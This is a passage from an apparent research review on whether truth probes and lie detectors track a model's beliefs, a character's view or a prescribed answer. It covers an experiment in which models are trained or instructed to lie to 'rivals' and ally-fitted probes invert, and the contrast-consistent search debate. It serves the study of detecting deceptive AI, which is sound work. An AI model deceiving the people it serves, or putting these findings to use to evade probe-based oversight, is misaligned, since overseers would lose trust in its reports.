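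so α/β = p²/q². If the routed signal is about 1.7 times as large as the actual one, the probe gives it three times the weight, as in the first row. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also tends to favour the larger signal. What the probe learns therefore depends on which signal is larger at the token and layer where it reads.

### What to expect at each reading position

In the models discussed here, an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. A probe that reads the activation at the word "blue" in Anna's clause will therefore give the same output whichever question follows the text. But because the two colours share a format, a value decoder trained on factual clauses will probably output "blue" for Anna's clause without indicating that this is only her belief. An instruction at the start of the prompt, such as one telling the model to speak as Anna,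 could also change these activations.

The router selects a frame at the end of the question, but both colours may still be readable. For example, probes recovered both the real and the painted colour after "Consider the cup". Even then, a probe may not connect each colour to the right object. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* also describes texts in which two objects each have a real and a painted colour. At the mention of one object, probes recovered its colours only 7 to 9 percentage points more accurately than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. A value decoder at this position may partly be detecting which colours appear in the text, regardless of which object they belong to.

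Just before the answer, the last layers have to favour the word that the model will output, so we expect the routed value to dominate and α to be large. But when the researchers converted the activations at intermediate layers into scores for possible next words, both the real colour and the alternative scored well above colours that the text never mentioned. A probe near the answer could therefore pick up a mixture of both values.

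Most published probes read at this stage or later. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight, including probes that read the last token of a statement, the tokens of the model's response, the marker that ends its turn, or its yes-or-no reply to a follow-up question. By then the model has processed the question and any instruction to play a character, so the routed frame could affect all of these readings.

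### Truth classifiers and lie detectors face different cases

The two-part score applies most directly to a truth classifier, which may have to judge any statement in any context. A lie detector scores only what the model has said. If the model reports the routed value correctly, r is +1 for every answer, whether it answers for itself or for Anna. With the weights from the first row of the table, an honest answer scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and a false answer on Anna's behalf scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The detector ranks the two correctly, but with a cut-off at 0 it classifies both as true.

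The reversal appears only if the researcher also scores the answer the model did not give. In Anna's context, "The cup is red" scores −0.6, below the false answer. So an experiment that compares in-character falsehoods with honest answers from ordinary conversations could yield a good AUROC for a probe that mostly follows the routed frame.

When a researcher does compare true and false statements within Anna's frame, an AUROC near 0 shows the reversal. An AUROC near 1 shows that the probe's ranking follows reality in this context, although α could still be anything below β. A result near 0.5 is the hardest to interpret. The two signals may cancel, as in the second row of the table, or the activations may no longer contain the fact in a form the probe can use. The model may also have answered for Anna on half the items and for reality on the rest, in which case a probe that follows the routed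 frame perfectly would average 0.5. Splitting the results by the model's answers would identify this last case.

### The ally-and-rival game

The closest empirical counterpart to this argument involves deception rather than a character's belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can score far below chance while the truth remains easy to read from the same activations. The below-chance scores on deceptive models that prompted the paper therefore need not mean that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, though that is a natural interpretation.

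The experiment is a simple game. A system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial:

| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
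| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter, if K means 1 and L means 0 | K | L |

Because the letters change, a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to output. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. The original version rewarded them with +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for lying to a rival, and penalised the opposite behaviour. Other models received only an instruction to deceive rivals. At each layer, Jayabahu trained a logistic-regression probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer.

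The true value and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on these trials receive the same activations and labels, so they are the same probe.

Its two AUROCs on rival trials must then sum to one, just as a probe's AUROCs against reality and the routed frame do when the two always disagree. Switching labels turns every correctly ordered pair of trials into an incorrectly ordered one, and a tie counts as half either way. Suppose two rival trials with true value 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with true value 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with true value 1 scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 against the truth and 0.75 against the prescribed answer.

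Jayabahu checked this sum at 751 combinations of model set-up and layer, and it held to within rounding error. The check only confirms that the code works, since the result follows from the labels. The experiments were needed to find out which of the two AUROCs would be high, because the labels do not determine that.

### What happened on rival trials

The main result comes from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that Jayabahu trained until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 against the truth on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the true value as the label throughout, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Other models gave more varied results for ally-fitted probes:

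| Model | How it learned the game | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
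| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probes in the last two rows did not invert. Each of these models gave every rival the same answer, which is why they appear to lie about half the time. The Llama model always answered 1, which was true whenever the bit was 1 and false whenever it was 0. Its answer to a rival therefore did not depend on the truth, although the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. The labels had the same structure as in the other rows, so perfect aliasing alone can't explain why some probes invert.

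The third possible outcome, a loss of signal, also occurred. A Qwen2.5-14B model trained with rewards, but not on the version of the game with changing letters, lied on 69% of rival trials. The ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.518 on this model, close to chance.

How often a model lies doesn't predict its ally-fitted probe's score well. When instructed to deceive in a version of the game where it answered with the digit itself, Mistral-7B lied to every rival, yet its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970. It also told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it hadn't really learned to treat the two groups differently. In every recorded set-up where a model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or less at the last layer. Jayabahu treats this as a pattern in the data, not an established rule.

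Layer depth also had a large effect. In the reward-trained Gemma model, ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials correctly through layer 16 of 42. In one run, the AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. We would expect this from the two-part score if the signal for the coming answer outgrows the signal for the stated bit in later layers. Jayabahu did not measure the sizes of the two signals, so this explanation is a guess.

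### Why fitting on both kinds of trial works

We can see what the rival trials add by substituting the prescribed answer for the routed value in the two-part score. Suppose we want true statements to score +1.2 on both ally and rival trials. Ally trials require α + β = 1.2. Rival trials require β − α = 1.2, because r is the opposite of a. The only solution is α = 0 and β = 1.2. Ally trials alone would not determine α and β, because they give one equation for two unknowns.

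Flipping the sign of an ally-fitted probe would not produce the mixed-fitted probe, because the flipped probe would be wrong about allies. Flipping would also give a cosine of −1 with the original direction. In four reward-trained models, the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted directions nearly coincided in the early layers, and the cosine between them fell to 0.53–0.59 by the last layer, an angle of about 55 degrees.

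von Klinski and colleagues used a similar remedy for lie detectors. They added questions to the training data for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, for example by telling the model always to say "No" when the right answer is "Yes". They included both answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. They then tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with arithmetic answers that were either correct but in the wrong format or incorrect but in the right one. A probe trained on much the same data without the added questions had an AUROC of 0.105, so it mostly ranked the obedient wrong answers as more truthful. The new probe scored 1.000. They designed its training data to remove this very confusion, so the perfect score is unsurprising, but the contrast shows how much the choice of examples matters.

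*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. These probes did poorly when the model was flattering a user or when the prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person, a role in which false statements are expected. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

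### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers comparing prompts or stages of training can fit a new probe for each condition or use one fixed probe for all of them. Jayabahu found that this choice can reverse the conclusion. The test used Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, and the model answered with the digit itself.

A single probe, fitted on one reference wording and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other 14 wordings. Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which alone would suggest that some wordings drastically change how the model represents the truth. The refitted and frozen probes differed most on a wording that required the model to lie on every rival request. The refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified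 every held-out ally trial correctly.

These two probes read identical activations, so the difference between them can't come from the model. In the two-part score, their α + β would be about the same but split differently between α and β. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread either, since two wordings that produced lies on about 80% of rival trials gave refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

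A frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning across conditions, so it can miss information that a refitted probe would find. Jayabahu also fitted mixed probes on the version of the game where the model is told the bit, then applied them unchanged to the version where it has to work the bit out. On the reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

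*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first turn of question-answering dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B and left it unchanged for later turns. The probe's output moved with the answer that the model kept. Since the probe was fixed, the change must have come from the activations. The model may have revised its view of the fact, or only its choice of what to say.

### What the game leaves open

The prompt in the main experiments states the secret bit, so a mixed-fitted probe may be reading a retained copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts in which the model has to infer the bit. One prompt gives two queue lengths, 74 and 21 items, and defines the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma model, mixed-fitted probes did no better than chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. They could read a stated bit by layer 4, so the delay suggests that the later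 probe was not reading a copied token.

However, the near-total reversal did not reappear in this version. Ally-fitted probes fell no lower than 0.374 on Gemma and 0.285 on Qwen2.5-14B. Both models also played less reliably, lying to rivals on 55% and 64% of trials and giving allies the right answer on 73% and 86%. Three attempts to train a model, using rewards, to deceive about an inferred bit all failed. We therefore don't know how an ally-fitted probe would behave on a model that reliably deceives about something it has inferred.

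The mixed-fitted probes also learned from more trials than the ally-fitted ones (700 against about 350), and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The perfect scores show that the true bit is linearly readable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels rather than from the extra trials. Nobody has tested whether extra ally trials alone would have raised the score from 0.006 to 1.000, but it seems unlikely to me, since they would have carried the same ambiguity.

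For the question about Anna, the most important limitation is that nobody in the game's prompt believes the flag is 0. The model produces 0 for a rival by reversing the flag's true value, not by retrieving a value that the text attributes to someone. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can track a prescribed answer instead of the truth, but it doesn't test whether a probe would track a character's belief. In the main runs, the model always gave rivals the prescribed answer, so the results also can't show whether the probe follows the task's rule or the answer the model is about to give.

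Jayabahu also added each probe's direction to the activations to see how much this changed what the model told rivals. In an instructed Gemma model, the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% on rival trials where the bit was 1. The mixed-fitted direction, which was the better guide to the truth, moved it only between 37% and 52%. Marks and Tegmark had used a similar intervention as evidence that a model uses its truth direction. But a direction can apparently have a strong effect on answers even when it ranks true and false values backwards.

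### Why shared storage is neither necessary nor sufficient

A probe could still fail on a model with fully tagged storage. Even if the model stored Anna's belief (blue) and the real color (red) in completely different formats, it would have to bring blue to the point where it produces the answer to a question about Anna. A probe trained there only on cases where the coming answer was true could track blue as easily as red. The ally-and-rival game is a real example, because the prompt contains only one value for the flag and the ally-fitted probe still inverts.

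Shared storage doesn't force a probe to follow the wrong frame either. Steele and colleagues found that the frame is perfectly readable at the colour word, in directions outside the slot. But a linear probe can't correct its scores with the frame marker alone. Let f be +1 when the routed frame is reality and −1 when it is Anna's. Whenever Anna is wrong, a = r × f, so recovering r means multiplying a by f, and a linear probe can only add them. Adding f would shift every score under Anna's frame by the same amount without changing the ranking. A linear probe can rank statements by reality only if the model has already combined the value and the frame into something that tracks the actual value.

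Models seem to do this at least some of the time. The probes that Zhu and colleagues trained for the all-knowing observer depended on such a signal. So did the probes that recovered the cup's real colour at its later mention, even though the text also gave it a painted colour. A truth probe trained on texts where Anna is sometimes wrong could use the same signal, and its training labels would penalise it for following the colour she believes the cup to be.

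## Contrast-consistent search and the opinions of simulated characters

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels that would penalise it for following a character who is wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations alone, because people won't always know the right answers and may pass on their own mistakes in the labels they write. The debate over CCS, which ran mostly from 2022 to 2024, produced some of the earliest controlled tests of whether a probe tracks a character's opinion instead of the facts.

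### How CCS finds a direction without labels

CCS relies on the fact that a clear question can't have both "Yes" and "No" as its right answer. It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two is true.
2. Run both through the model and record the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
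3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation μ⁺ from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation μ⁻ from every "No" activation.
4. Train a linear probe on the results, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where φ̃ is the activation after step 3.

The members of a pair differ most obviously in their last word, so without the third step, normalisation, a probe could separate every pair perfectly by detecting "Yes". Normalisation gives the two groups the same average, and Burns and colleagues hoped that the main remaining difference within a pair would be which member is true.

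In place of labels, training minimises the average over all pairs of two terms:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one of the two is close to 0. The second term is not enough on its own either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving 0 to everything.

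To answer a question, CCS averages what the two members imply:

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

Training doesn't determine whether a value above 0.5 means "Yes" or "No", because a consistent probe has the same loss when we reverse all its answers. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better result, which takes one bit of information from the test labels. They also suggested that conjunctions could show which values mean "Yes" without labels, since "A and B" can't be true unless both parts are.

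*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across the models, excluding one that had been trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%.

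Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to test whether CCS would stay accurate when a model's answers got worse. Most models weren't affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS may have ignored the misleading context, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than the falsehoods. The result held only when CCS read activations from the encoder, the half of the model that processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of the model's own answers. We would expect a probe near the output to follow the output, although this prompt didn't ask the model to take anyone's viewpoint.

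### The same loss for the truth and for Anna

Burns had argued that a model would have few enough features that behave like truth for researchers to find the model's own beliefs among them. A superhuman model might have three: what a human would believe, what an aligned AI would believe and what a misaligned one would. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, doubted this because language models are so good at role-play. A model that can write as an anarcho-syndicalist or a banal liberal might have hundreds of such features, which disagree with each other in complicated ways. Huben also noted that Burns and colleagues had scored CCS against the right answers rather than the model's beliefs, so their results couldn't show which of these features CCS had found.

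We can check this worry with the red cup that Anna believes is blue. The contrast pair is "Is the cup blue? Yes" and "Is the cup blue? No".

| Probe | p("Yes") | p("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the facts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tracks Anna's opinion | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

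The loss rules out the last two probes. It is the same for the first two because Anna's opinions are as consistent as the facts. If she were wrong about everything, choosing the better sign would turn the second probe into the first. But if she is right about half the questions, the second probe is 50% accurate with either sign.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes far beyond opinions. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. Their first theorem states that the probe with

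p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

has the lowest possible CCS loss, and that its averaged prediction is h(q). The proof is a substitution:

L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0

p̃(q) = ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

So h could be Anna's answer, the right answer or whether the question has an even number of letters, and the loss would be zero in each case.

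A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes with outputs in between. It uses a continuous version of "exclusive or":

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

This equals a when b is 0, and 1 − a when b is 1. Take any probe p, let f be the yes-or-no classifier it produces, and let g be any other classifier. The new probe

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

has the same loss as p but classifies questions as g does. In words, we keep the probe's outputs wherever f and g agree, and replace each output with one minus itself wherever they disagree.

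The theorem needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues instead took the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Suppose a probe gives 0.8 and 0.1 to a pair, and we replace each output p with 1 − p to get 0.2 and 0.9. The consistency loss and the corrected confidence loss both stay at 0.01, but the original confidence loss rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

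The theorems show that the loss can't single out truth, but they don't show that CCS will find something else. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach a particular probe with optimal loss, or that the probe's formula may be unable to express it. A linear probe can follow Anna's opinion only if the model's activations have a direction along which the "Yes" and "No" versions differ in opposite ways depending on what she thinks. There may be no such direction for the number of letters in a question. If several suitable directions exist, which one CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the details of training.

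### Why the largest difference tends to win

Burns and colleagues had already compared CCS with a much simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), with no consistency or confidence loss, PCA had an average accuracy of 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, concluded that nearly all of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs and very little from the new loss.

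PCA can do this well because it rewards nearly the same things. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two members along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the members lie far from zero, as the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to the total when they lie on opposite sides of zero, as the consistency loss requires.

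The same formula suggests that PCA can pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth when the opinion shifts activations more. As in the earlier mass-mean example, let Anna's opinion shift an activation by ±p and the facts shift it by ±q along a perpendicular line. If Anna is right half the time, the differences within pairs have a variance of 4p² along the first line and 4q² along the second. PCA picks the line with the larger variance, so if p is 10% larger than q, the probe's output depends only on Anna's opinion. A mass-mean probe with correct labels would track only the facts, because Anna's opinion would average out. This is a simplified picture of PCA, but it may also apply to CCS, since Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

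*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) showed that CCS doesn't pick out a unique direction even when no character is involved. Roger trained a CCS probe, then another with a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for instance, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Burns replied that the important question was whether the 20 probes classified statements the same way, which would make them equivalent for practical purposes. They might well do so on these datasets, where no viewpoint conflicts with the facts, and still classify statements about Anna's cup differently.

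Roger's other checks also weakened the case that CCS works by finding something with the logical structure of truth:

- Probes with random weights and no training averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better sign helps them, so 50% is too low a baseline.
- A probe that gives 0.4 to every statement has a CCS loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this, although their answers were mostly right.
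- On GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text, adding "That's right!" after the answer could sharply reduce accuracy at the last layer. Reading eight layers earlier worked better.

Training on labels doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's supervised classifiers on LLaMA-30B, a larger Meta model. The classifiers were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts from a topic left out of training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Scores this far below 50% suggest that the classifiers often judged a sentence as if the negation weren't there.

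Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts still reached only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. A character's viewpoint is therefore one of many features a probe might pick up instead of truth, and some of the others are much more mundane.

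### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind next tested which features the unsupervised methods find in practice. Besides CCS and PCA, they used k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters. For each method, they trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting points. They ran these tests on T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

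In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and one of two verdicts, "positive" or "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all judged the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% with it. PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. The effect was less consistent on other datasets and weaker on T5-FLAN-XXL.

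It may seem odd that this works at all, because both members of a pair end with the same random word and CCS looks for differences within pairs. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose one direction has these values:

| | Verdict "positive" | Verdict "negative" |
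|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Banana" | +1 | −1 |
| Ends with "Shed" | −1 | +1 |

The two members of every pair have opposite values along this direction, so a probe along it would have a low CCS loss. But whether the "positive" member has +1 or −1 depends only on the random word, so the probe's output would carry no information about the films.

### Alice's stated opinion

The second experiment replaced the random word with a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ended with "What do you think? I think it is" and one of the two verdicts. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. T5-11B gave similar results, but T5-FLAN-XXL did so only when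 the prompt repeated her opinion several times in different words.

This probe seems to read a character's belief instead of the facts. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that it may only detect whether two words match. If Alice's opinion is "positive", the member of the pair that ends with "positive" repeats her word and the other member does not. The values would match those in the table above, with Alice's word in place of "Banana" or "Shed". A word-matching probe and an Alice-tracking probe would give the same output for every review, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

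This is a serious limitation if we want to know whose view a probe reports. The random-word experiment shows that CCS can pick up such a combination when nobody holds an opinion, so we don't need Alice's beliefs to explain the result. A more informative test would convey her opinion without using either verdict, for example by mentioning that she walked out halfway through the film. A second control could include the word "positive" without attributing it to anyone.

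It is also unclear whose view the model was about to report, because the question about what "you" think comes right after a statement that everyone copies Alice. Laurito and colleagues tested smaller models with and without Alice's opinion in the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-3 judged 93% of reviews correctly without it and 92% with it. Its accuracy would have fallen to about 50% if it had copied her random opinions, so it evidently didn't. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68% to 59% when her opinion was included.

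On that model, CCS probes averaged only 56% accuracy when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but few of them followed her. Most followed neither Alice nor the review. Logistic regression reached 85% on held-out reviews, so a linear probe could still read the sentiment from the activations. This test is more informative than the corresponding one by Farquhar and colleagues, who scored logistic regression on its training examples.

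### Alice's unstated opinion

Word matching can't explain the third experiment, because the prompt doesn't state Alice's answer to the final question. The task was to choose which of two topics a text is about. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which the prompt explained by describing her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". The prompt ended with Alice choosing a topic for a new text. The viewpoint is also clearer here than in the film experiment, since a model that continues this prompt well should produce Alice's answer.

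Half the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other half, so a probe that followed Alice would be right about the other topics and wrong about companies. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this. The rest were right about both, although the two groups differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic even for companies.

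The other models didn't show the same effect. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate throughout. On T5-11B, CCS seemed to learn whether a text was about a company with every prompt.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, and none of their CCS probes followed Alice. The model's own answers did change, though:

| Mistral-7B's own answers | Alice always right | Alice avoids "company" |
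|---|---|---|
| Right about companies | 96% | 39% |
| Right about other topics | 98% | 62% |

The model therefore gave Alice's answer to 61% of the company questions, while most CCS probes on the same model continued to track the right answer. This is evidence against the idea that probes always follow whichever viewpoint the model is about to report. The reading position may explain the result, because CCS adds an answer to the prompt and reads the activation after it, when the model no longer has to predict Alice's answer. The model also became much less accurate on topics where Alice is right, so it may have learned to answer wrongly in general rather than to follow her particular rule.

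Laurito and colleagues think the difference from Chinchilla is probably due to model size, since Mistral-7B has a tenth as many parameters and may represent Alice's bias less clearly. Nobody seems to have tested this on models of different sizes from one family. The Chinchilla result is the best evidence from this period that an unsupervised probe can follow a character. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and applies to about half the probes from one method.

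### Changing the wording of the prompt

In the last of these experiments, which added no competing answer, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla TruthfulQA questions in three versions. The plain version only asked whether an answer was true. The second began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The third presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith, whose responses would follow. The unsupervised probes were less accurate with the plain version than with the other two.

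Laurito and colleagues found a similar pattern on Mistral-7B with a different set of true and false claims:

| | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Supervised probes did equally well with all three prompts, so the truth was about equally available each time. The instructions seem to have made it stand out more among the other differences. The literal prompt, which left out the professor, worked almost as well as the one that included him, so he made little difference. The results are therefore weak evidence that the probes had switched to an expert's beliefs, especially as the model's own answers were worst when it was told to answer as the expert.

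### What later unsupervised methods changed

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to keep CCS from finding distracting features instead of truth. They average the two activations in each pair. Truth has opposite effects on the two activations, so it should cancel out of the average, while "Banana" or Alice's opinion remains. They then cluster the averages and apply the normalisation step of CCS separately within each cluster.

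A cluster in which Alice always thinks the review is positive shows why this helps. Every "positive" verdict there matches her opinion and every "negative" one conflicts with it. Agreement with Alice is therefore constant within each group of verdicts, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The sentiment of the reviews still varies within each group, so it remains.

| Mistral-7B, accuracy on the reviews | Original normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
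|---|---|---|
| CCS, random words | 53% | 77% |
| PCA, random words | 51% | 81% |
| CCS, Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% |
| PCA, Alice's stated opinion | 68% | 69% |

The method would remove a word-matching signal and a signal for Alice's belief in the same way, so its success doesn't show which one the probes had detected. It made almost no difference to the results of the Professor Smith experiment. If every prompt in a dataset puts the model in the same role, there are no separate clusters for the method to find. Laurito and colleagues state that the method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

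Contrast-consistent reflection, which Schouten and colleagues introduced, changes the geometry instead. A linear CCS probe defines a boundary between true and false, and asks that the two members of a pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of it. The new method asks for more: each member should be the other's mirror image. For a boundary perpendicular to the unit vector w, training minimises the average of

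‖x⁺ − (I − 2wwᵀ)x⁻‖

where the matrix in brackets carries out the reflection. Suppose that w = (1, 0) and the pair is (2, 1) and (−2, 3). The two members are equally far from the boundary, so a linear CCS probe can give them probabilities that sum to one. But the mirror image of (−2, 3) is (2, 3), which is 2 away from (2, 1), so the new loss is 2. Schouten and colleagues report that training settles on a solution more reliably and that the resulting probes otherwise behave much like CCS. A character's opinion can have mirror-image effects just as truth can, so there is no reason to expect the change to help with Anna. They deliberately avoided texts about particular people, so their experiments don't test this.

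Subtracting averages can also remove information about truth. This happens if the right answer to every training question is "Yes", because truth is then constant within each group. Cluster normalisation removes Alice's opinion in the same way. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) showed that CCS can fail when the right answers in the training data are unbalanced. A researcher without labels can't easily check for this imbalance.

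Prominent features were still a problem in March 2026, when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared CCS and PCA with newer methods in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some of the newer methods combined many probes, and others added labelled examples from an easy task to the CCS loss. On political claims, most methods separated statements by political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt asked about truth. If a probe simply read out whatever the question selects, that instruction should have been enough. A combination of PCA directions avoided the mistake on this dataset, but not on another where the distracting feature was the toxicity of comments. No method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues recommend evaluating new methods on datasets that contain such distractions, because when people most need an unsupervised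 probe, they would have no labels to reveal that it had failed.

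## Truth probes when the context contradicts the facts

A prompt can contradict the facts without mentioning anyone like Anna or Alice. It might label a true statement incorrect, or include a long conversation in which the model has already defended a falsehood. If a truth probe's output changes in such a context, there are two possible explanations. The model may still represent the fact while the probe follows another viewpoint that the context has selected. Or the context may have changed the model's own assessment, in which case the probe's output should change too. Both explanations fit the change in output, so we need other evidence to choose between them.

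### Premises that the prompt calls incorrect

Schouten and colleagues measured how premises affect probes' estimates. One of their prompts contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight and a proposed answer, such as December. It also includes relevant premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The prompt can label the premises "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe estimates how likely the proposed answer is to be right. The researchers also replaced the premises with unrelated statements or random letters, or removed them.

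Let p(h) be the probe's estimate with no premises, p(h; q⁺) its estimate with premises called correct, and p(h; q⁻) its estimate with the same premises called incorrect. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

and two error scores express other changes as multiples of it:

E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

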